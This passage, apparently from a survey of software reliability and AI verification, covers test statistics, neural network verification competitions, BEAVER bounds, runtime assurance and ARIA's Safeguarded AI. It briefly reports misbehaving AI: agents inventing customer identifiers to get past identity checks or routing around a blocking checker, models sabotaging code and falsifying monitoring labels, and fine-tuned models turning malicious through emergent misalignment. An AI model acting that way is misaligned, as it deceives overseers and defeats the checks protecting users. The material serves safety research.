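The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests were 100 different inputs, each repeated 100 times. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, this amounts to 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. A language model's responses vary, so the repeats add information, but only about those 100 prompts.

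The tests also have to match the mix of requests the system gets in use. Suppose a system fails on one in ten requests in Welsh, which make up 2% of its use but none of its tests. It could pass 10,000 tests and then fail on 2 in every 1,000 requests, nearly seven times the supposed upper bound. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so its record is weak evidence of how the cars would handle snow. An average over typical use also can't show how a system will handle attacks, because someone who has read the code of the division function can enter 199,999,999 on the first try.

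Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the system changes. Most fixes help, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Waymo's figures combine all versions of its software, so they describe an average of past versions rather than the current one.

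Reliability growth models try to use failures from before a fix to estimate reliability after it, by extrapolating the trend as programmers remove faults. Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because testing tends to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six programs to the reliability that aircraft need, and found that reaching just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

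### Evidence other than clean runs

A team with good reasons to trust a system before testing it needs fewer hours of failure-free testing, but its confidence then rests mostly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before testing starts. A developer's good record may not justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short.

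Doubt about a claimed failure rate can also add more to the estimated probability of failure than the claimed rate itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* for treating an expert's confidence formally. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the overall probability of failure per use is about 1 in 100.

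Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that proofs and good development practices are evidence that a program has no faults, rather than that it has a particular failure rate. This could help with systems that run for decades. If a program has a 90% chance of having no faults, the chance that it will ever fail is at most 10%, the same as for the aircraft fleet above. If it does have faults, it might still fail many times.

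Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in 10^12 runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder to handle, so different programmers get the same ones wrong. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can test independence at the level aircraft need. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none.

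Faster testing helps some systems more than others. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and testers could try one every tenth of a second, a test that would otherwise take more than a million years would take 1.3 years. A flight controller receives about ten inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in every case.

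Cheap computing has since made much larger tests possible. A million simulated aircraft running 100 times faster than real time would complete three billion simulated flight hours in 30 hours. Littlewood and Strigini accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible, but warn that the main doubts are then about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each output is right.

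Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs needed to estimate how often a rare failure happens. Suppose an aircraft is in danger only if three sensors fail on the same flight, and each fails on one flight in a thousand. If the failures are independent, this happens once in a billion flights. Engineers can instead simulate flights on which each sensor fails half the time, so that all three fail on about one run in eight. To correct for the change, they count each such run as (0.001/0.5)^3 = 8 × 10^-9 of a failure, and the average over all runs comes out at about 10^-9. A thousand runs would usually give an answer within 20% of the true value. In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues reported that a related method made tests of self-driving cars between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. Researchers now also estimate how often language models produce rare outputs.

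The correction works only if the engineers know the true probabilities, including how often failures happen together. If ice blocks all three sensors on one flight in a million, the real risk is about a thousand times greater than the simulation's estimate.

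## Can a neural network be verified?

Testing can only put a limit on how often a system fails. For some neural networks, engineers can also prove that a certain kind of failure never happens over a whole set of inputs. The usual task is to show that

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) is in a set Y.

A common example is local robustness in image classifiers. X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in any colour value, and Y contains every output that gives the correct label the highest score. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If each number can go up or down by 1, X contains up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1465. A proof of local robustness covers all of these images, but it doesn't cover a photograph of the same object in fog or from another angle.

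Other properties cover much larger sets of inputs. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Each network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is a short distance straight ahead and approaching.

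Guy Katz and colleagues published ten such properties in 2017. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

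### A network with two hidden units

The main methods fit on a very small network. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU, as before, turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the size of x without its sign, so it can't exceed 1. Suppose an engineer wants a tool to prove this.

Bound propagation passes ranges through the network one layer at a time, like the interval analysis of ordinary programs. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The resulting bound, y ≤ 2, is true but too weak, because the calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

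Linear relaxation keeps track of this connection by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). This gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the tool adds the two lines, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1. For lower bounds, it can use the line αx with any slope α from 0 to 1 and choose the slope that gives the tightest result.

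Bounds made from lines aren't always tight. If the network instead computed ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the output would always be 0. But the upper line for the first unit is (x + 1)/2 and the best lower line for the second is x/2, so the tool can prove only that the output is at most 1/2.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and if x is between −1 and 0, it is exactly 0. The difference is therefore 0 in both cases. The same split lets plain intervals prove y ≤ 1 for the original network, because one of its two units is always zero in each half. A full tool repeats these steps:

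1. Calculate bounds on the output over the current set of inputs.
2. If the bounds prove the property, move on to the next set. If a search finds a counterexample, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the set in two, either by cutting the range of one input or by fixing whether one unit's input is positive or negative.

Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, a ReLU network is a linear formula, so the method eventually settles every case. But the problem is NP-complete, and the worst networks can take far too long. A unit may need a split only if its input can be positive for some points in X and negative for others, so proofs are usually much easier when X is small.

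### How large are the networks that tools can verify?

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each test consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time, but loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The tool with the most points on each benchmark (a group of related tests) gets a score of 100, and the others score in proportion.

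The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN, a tool whose development is led from the University of Illinois, won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points on the regular benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2) and PyRAT (1,228.4). It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and tunes the slopes of the relaxation's lower lines.

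α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular tests, or 95%. This is a little flattering, because 1,080 of them involved tiny sentence classifiers. Without these, it solved 92%. The results on six of the benchmarks show that size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify:

| Networks in the 2025 competition | Parameters in each | Tests solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
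| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 was the largest network, but some of its tests changed only one pixel, which leaves few units undecided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, and the benchmark's designers had simplified them and removed the easiest tests. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. Most large language models are transformers, and they can have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG16.

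*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports similar results for a larger set of 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular tests (94%). A new tool, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while α,β-CROWN builds on research that began in 2018.

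SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of what branch and bound adds. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, without splitting. It found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but completed far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). Part of the gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier for ten kinds of object, trained to resist changes of 2 levels out of 255 in every colour value. It labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% that the label was correct and would stay the same under any such change. For a similar network trained to resist changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Given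 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 checks across six of these networks.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

In 2025 the organisers found that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers. Many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, so a property proved by a narrow margin may fail when the network runs on a real machine.

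Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the tools twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one in a million. On the classifiers with 100 classes, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 tests, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of these answers had to be wrong. NNV came first on this benchmark under exact scoring but last with the tolerance, with 19 wrong answers and −1,140 points. On larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

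Another benchmark consisted of 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. CORA reported proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12, and both received points for these proofs under the exact rule. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had proposed the benchmark.

The 2026 rules required every counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers reran each one in the same fixed software environment. A counterexample that narrowly missed breaking the property could still earn points, but could no longer count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment also rounds its results, so borderline cases remain. They eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, much as a proof assistant's kernel does.

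### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large for these methods, researchers can certify a modified classifier instead. Randomised smoothing resembles the averaging that could weaken the bank's backdoor. It alters the copies of an input with random noise and returns the network's most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and one answer comes up with probability p, where p is more than a half, then no change to the input smaller than

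σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58, measured as the straight-line distance between the two inputs.

This works for a network of any size, because it requires only the network's answers. But engineers have to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. Each answer also takes many runs.

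### A tree of possible responses

A useful guarantee for a language model has to bound the probability of an unacceptable response. Each sentence classifier in VNN-COMP takes 30 numbers that a separate language model has computed from a sentence. The proofs cover only the small classifier, so they don't provide such a guarantee for the language model.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that calculates such bounds for one prompt at a time. It requires access to the model's token probabilities and an oracle, a program that checks whether a complete response is acceptable and always gives the same result for the same response.

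BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. The root is an empty response, and each branch adds one token and multiplies in its probability. The ends of the branches explored so far form the frontier, which contains acceptable responses, violations and unresolved text. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so the probability of an acceptable response is

- at least the total for the acceptable responses found so far, and
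- at most 1 minus the total for the violations found so far.

At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved response. If the response is complete, the oracle checks it. If not, one forward pass (a single run of the network) gives the probability of every possible next token.

Suppose the prompt asks for Ann's private email address, and any response that reveals it is a violation. With invented probabilities, and treating the address as one token, the first three forward passes might go like this:

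| Pass | Text extended | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "Sorry" 0.60, Ann's address 0.30, all other tokens 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | response ends 0.54 (acceptable), continues 0.06 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 3 | Ann's address | response ends 0.24 (violation), continues 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The model therefore gives an acceptable response with a probability between 54% and 76%. The 22% between these bounds is unresolved, but the bounds are already valid, so BEAVER could stop here. It could also skip the third pass, because nothing the model adds can take back an address it has already revealed. All 0.30 then counts as a violation, and the upper bound falls to 0.70. This shortcut works for any rule that is a safety property in the technical sense.

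Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among methods of this kind, taking the most probable item first requires the fewest passes to resolve everything with a probability above some tolerance, such as 0.001. Any such method must extend every unfinished text above the tolerance. A continuation is never more probable than the text it extends, so BEAVER extends all of these texts before any others.

### Results on five language models

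Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They checked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, using 300 prompts for each task, which combined ordinary test requests with instructions designed to provoke violations. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of producing a violation, and safe otherwise. BEAVER left a prompt unclassified if its bounds on that chance were too wide to tell.

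| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many, and nearly half of the verdicts were still open. On email addresses, the two methods reached similar verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

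The sampling method in this comparison also had to reach certainty. It drew complete responses and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones, so repeats didn't help. If a small chance of error were acceptable, ordinary statistics would be enough to classify many of these prompts. The limit of 2,500 passes allows about 78 responses of 32 tokens. If 20 of them were violations, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the true rate above 15%, which is enough to call the prompt risky. The factor of 7.6 is therefore an advantage over other methods that give certainty, rather than over sampling in general.

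### Bounds from one side

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that searches only for harmful responses. The method first compares the model's internal activations on examples of harmful and harmless text. It then favours text that is fairly probable and whose activations resemble those of the harmful examples. The total probability of the harmful responses found is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. If the activations are a poor guide, the search finds less, but the bound is still valid.

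In one test on a model with 3 billion parameters, after 1,000 tokens this gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10^-7 on the probability of a harmful response. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, so its 95% confidence interval was 0 to 5.2%. Under the new lower bound, sending that prompt a billion times would produce at least 400 harmful responses on average. In a test on another model, the bound was about 2 × 10^-14. This proves that a harmful response is possible, but the risk would hardly matter unless the true rate is much higher.

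A lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe, but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method and report that, with the same budget for each prompt, it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did and none as safe. But they tested whether the probability of a violation exceeded 10%, while Nazeri and colleagues designed the method to find much rarer violations. BEAVER would normally not resolve a response with a probability of 10^-7.

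### Other prompts, longer responses and the judge

A BEAVER certificate covers one prompt, and changing a word requires a new calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the results to a large collection of prompts by sampling from it at random. They conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection's prompts about email addresses are risky for each of the five models. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27%. (Their introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but the detailed results support it only for email addresses.) These figures apply to that collection of hostile prompts, and users may send a very different mix.

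The responses were also short, at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. If a model had two equally likely choices at every token, each text of ten tokens would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop there without resolving anything. It therefore can't calculate useful bounds for the full output of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For two such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and calculated bounds only for the answer that followed. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

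When an agent uses a tool to open a file or web page, the contents become part of its input, so the tree would need a branch for everything the tool might return. The oracle would have to judge a command's effects as well as its text. The certificates also assume that software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, but many services adjust them.

Finally, the bounds are only as reliable as the oracle. In most of the tests that Nazeri and colleagues describe, the oracle was a short list of forbidden words, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful. For toxicity, BEAVER relied on Detoxify, a neural network that can make mistakes, and a response that Detoxify scores at 0.49 counts as acceptable because the limit is 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues correctly reply that ordinary benchmarks depend on the same judges, but a certificate can easily look more certain than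 a benchmark score.

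## Can guarantees cover what an AI system does in the world?

A bound on a language model's responses covers the text, but not what happens when a person acts on it or a computer runs it as a command. A proof about those effects also needs a description of the world the system acts on. Engineers already write such descriptions for machines whose main controller is too complicated to verify.

### A simple brake for a complicated driver

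In runtime assurance, a small program called a monitor watches the machine and switches control to a simple, verified backup when the main controller gets too close to a limit. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

Suppose a neural network drives a car, and the car must never hit a stationary obstacle ahead. If the brakes slow the car at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a = 8 m/s², this is 400/16 = 25 metres.

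The monitor can't wait until the gap is exactly 25 metres, because it checks only every T = 0.1 seconds and the network might accelerate in between. If the car can gain at most A = 3 m/s², the monitor leaves the network in control only while the gap d satisfies

d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2a.

The first two terms together give the furthest the car can travel before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. At 20 m/s, the three terms add up to about 27.8 metres. If the gap is smaller than that, the backup brakes until the car stops.

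The proof shows that the gap is never less than the stopping distance, v²/2a. This is an invariant, like the one in the proof of binary search. If the check passes, the invariant holds until the next check, whatever the network does. If the check fails, the backup system brakes, and every metre of braking shortens the gap and the stopping distance equally, so the invariant still holds. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it applies to any network that can't tamper with the monitor or the brakes.

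It does rest on assumptions about the car and the road. Suppose the backup takes over at 20 m/s, with a measured gap of 27.8 metres:

| Assumption | How it might fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the car by 8 m/s² | They manage only 4 on a wet road | The car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s |
| The sensors measure the gap correctly | The real gap is 20 metres | The car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s |
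| The obstacle stays still | A lorry rolls towards the car at 5 m/s | They collide, because the lorry would cover 12.5 metres while the car stops |
| Nothing appears within the stopping distance | A child steps out 15 metres ahead | The car hits the child at about 13 m/s |

Engineers could assume wet roads at all times, but the backup would then take over at about 53 metres, and the car would often brake for no reason.

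### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. Their proposal has three parts, all of which appear in the braking example:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. For the car, it consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking and acceleration.
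- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Here, the car must not hit the obstacle.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. It can produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from trained simulators nobody can interpret, through models experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read.

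The verifier can act as a gatekeeper that checks each proposed action and blocks any without a valid proof, so it doesn't have to analyse the AI itself. This avoids an objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that even a small model has a few billion weights, far too many for verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup that can bring the system to a safe state, because simply switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway, for example, would be dangerous.

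An earlier proposal, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), went further. It responded to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, AI chips would run only programs with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would also need one to operate. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation. This relies on the checker having no faults, and one came to light in Lean's kernel in July 2026.

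### Can the world model be good enough?

If a machine is to make DNA only when that DNA has been proved safe for humans, the proof would need a model of what DNA does to humans. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) points out that in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial state. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

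Proponents can reply that a narrower requirement needs a much simpler model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A checker could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, but this would not stop a new virus whose sequence isn't on the list. The paper also proposes an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal.

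The open internet poses a similar problem, because a harmless-looking request from an AI agent might trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server. To rule this out, the world model would have to describe every server the agent could contact.

People are also hard to predict, but a proof can cover everything they might do, just as the lift's behaviour space includes every pattern of button presses. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. It works well if the set of possible actions is small. But if a car's safety model allows for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, the car would have to crawl past every pavement. If the model of a chatbot's readers includes every possible response, any answer could be followed by a reader doing harm, so no answer can pass.

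Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, this guarantee falls to 37% after about 28 hours. The system may be much safer than that, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. But a useful guarantee over a long period needs a very small ε, and evidence for ε has to come from observation. By the rule of three, showing that ε is below one in a billion would take three billion steps without an error, or about nine and a half years. Approving the system for a short period and then checking it again keeps n small, but doesn't make ε easier to measure.

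They also reply that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks because a guarantee has to cover every route, whereas a plan needs only one that works. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds answers that someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather spend the time working through the threats directly.

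### Specifying harm and trusting the machine

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to define harm. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when shared out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" has no sharp boundary and warn that an AI may exploit the gap between harm and any measurable substitute for it. One could instead require a chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs.

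Nobody can formally define which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can sometimes avoid that problem by setting a requirement for the whole system, such as avoiding collisions, which they can define. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could help to write specifications and find cases where two specifications conflict. People still have to judge the result, as the work on verified software showed.

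The proof must also describe the actual machine. Engineers used a formal tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but Dickson notes that it covered only faults in the code, not a broken transistor or the landing itself. A buyer can't easily tell whether a machine's circuits match those in its proof, and a chatbot's user can't tell which model they are connected to. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building systems from simple, provable components, including hardware guaranteed to reveal tampering. Users would then depend on whoever made and inspected those components.

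AI has reduced one obstacle, the difficulty of writing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expected it to make proofs quick and easy to produce, and by 2026 it was writing proofs for widely used cryptographic software. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but argued that most of the difficulty lay in modelling and specification.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple launched the programme, which originally set out to build a gatekeeper for AI in critical systems. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes two of the nine teams chosen to work on applications. One is developing safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.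 Grid operators have not adopted this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees. The other team is checking AI systems that manage business processes.

ARIA has since changed direction twice. It first cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the team's £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It then dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems, though it let the first-phase projects finish, and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had wrongly assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

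Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. She still hopes to reach physical systems later, including some in which engineers certify a main controller, monitor and backup together. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

By early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while another team attacked the results. It had not yet announced the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* as it then stood. The new focus largely avoids the objections that Dickson raised, though ARIA gave other reasons for the change. The world model for an encryption library needs to describe little more than its inputs and what an attacker can do. Ammann also reports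 a precedent, in which components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

### What happens when a checker blocks an agent?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies relevant to specifying, verifying or enforcing safety rules for language-model agents, and identifies specification as the main bottleneck. In one test, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically correct in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. Newer models may do much better, but the result shows that a tool may accept a specification as well formed and still check the wrong thing.

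Methods for enforcing rules while an agent works are more mature. The Agent-C system prevents a model from generating a tool call that breaks a rule about the order of actions, and makes it generate a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Blocking actions can work much less well. In a study of agents that handled customer transactions, a checker stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past identity checks, and others tried to reach the same goal by different unsafe routes. In their review, Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The finding comes from one study, and they rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings at the lowest of four levels.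 They also found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task can take hundreds.

### Which requirements suit a guarantee?

Runtime checks work best when a requirement depends on a few things that the checker can measure and control. Permissions, resource limits and physical limits often qualify:

| Requirement | What the checker tracks | Main assumption |
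|---|---|---|
| An agent spends at most £500 a day without approval | The total spent so far | Every payment goes through the checker |
| A program uses at most 1,000 hours of processor time | The time used | The program can't start copies elsewhere |
| A robot arm stays inside a marked area | Its position, speed and stopping distance | The sensors and brakes work |

The wording still matters. If the first rule limited each payment instead of the daily total, an agent could make two payments of £499. An agent that obeys the rule could also email a colleague and persuade them to make the payment, which the checker would never detect.

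Security experts also consider such limits important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. In its ranking of priorities by importance, permission systems for AI agents came third and formal verification of security properties ninth. One author co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for agents.

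Truthfulness is much harder to guarantee, because a checker would need to know whether every possible claim is true. Manipulation is also hard to rule out, because it depends on the listener and the speaker's aim. "This offer ends tonight" may be useful information for one customer and unfair pressure on another. A shop could have a program compare every price and deadline in a chatbot's replies with the shop's records and block any reply that doesn't match. This would keep invented deadlines from reaching customers, but the chatbot could still use a real deadline to frighten someone into buying.

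## How are unforeseen behaviours of language models found?

Runtime checks, certificates such as BEAVER's and test sets only cover failures that someone has described in advance. A model can pass 10,000 questions about bombs, viruses and fraud and still do something that nobody thought to test. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers, any of which a test writer could easily have left out.

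Code coverage is little help in finding these behaviours, because a language model runs essentially the same code for every prompt. Typing "hello" achieves almost full line coverage. Researchers have no accepted measure of how much of the space of prompts they have tried, and they have to decide which parts of it to search.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a programming request with insecure code. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

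Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on the bad car advice gave a list that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

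*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three models, each fine-tuned on a single subject, gave misaligned responses to prompts outside that subject. Each model gave eight responses to each of 168 prompts. The share that were misaligned was 26.8% for the model trained on medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sport. At a rate of 27%, ten independent responses would include at least one that was misaligned about 96% of the time. The behaviour was therefore easy to observe, but a developer who tested a medical model only on medicine would have missed it.

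Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers its units compute as it processes text:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. This one had 2.1 million features, and many such features correspond to recognisable ideas.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions and picked 1,000 features that had become more active.
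3. They strengthened each feature in the original model to see whether misaligned responses appeared, and weakened the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether such responses went away.
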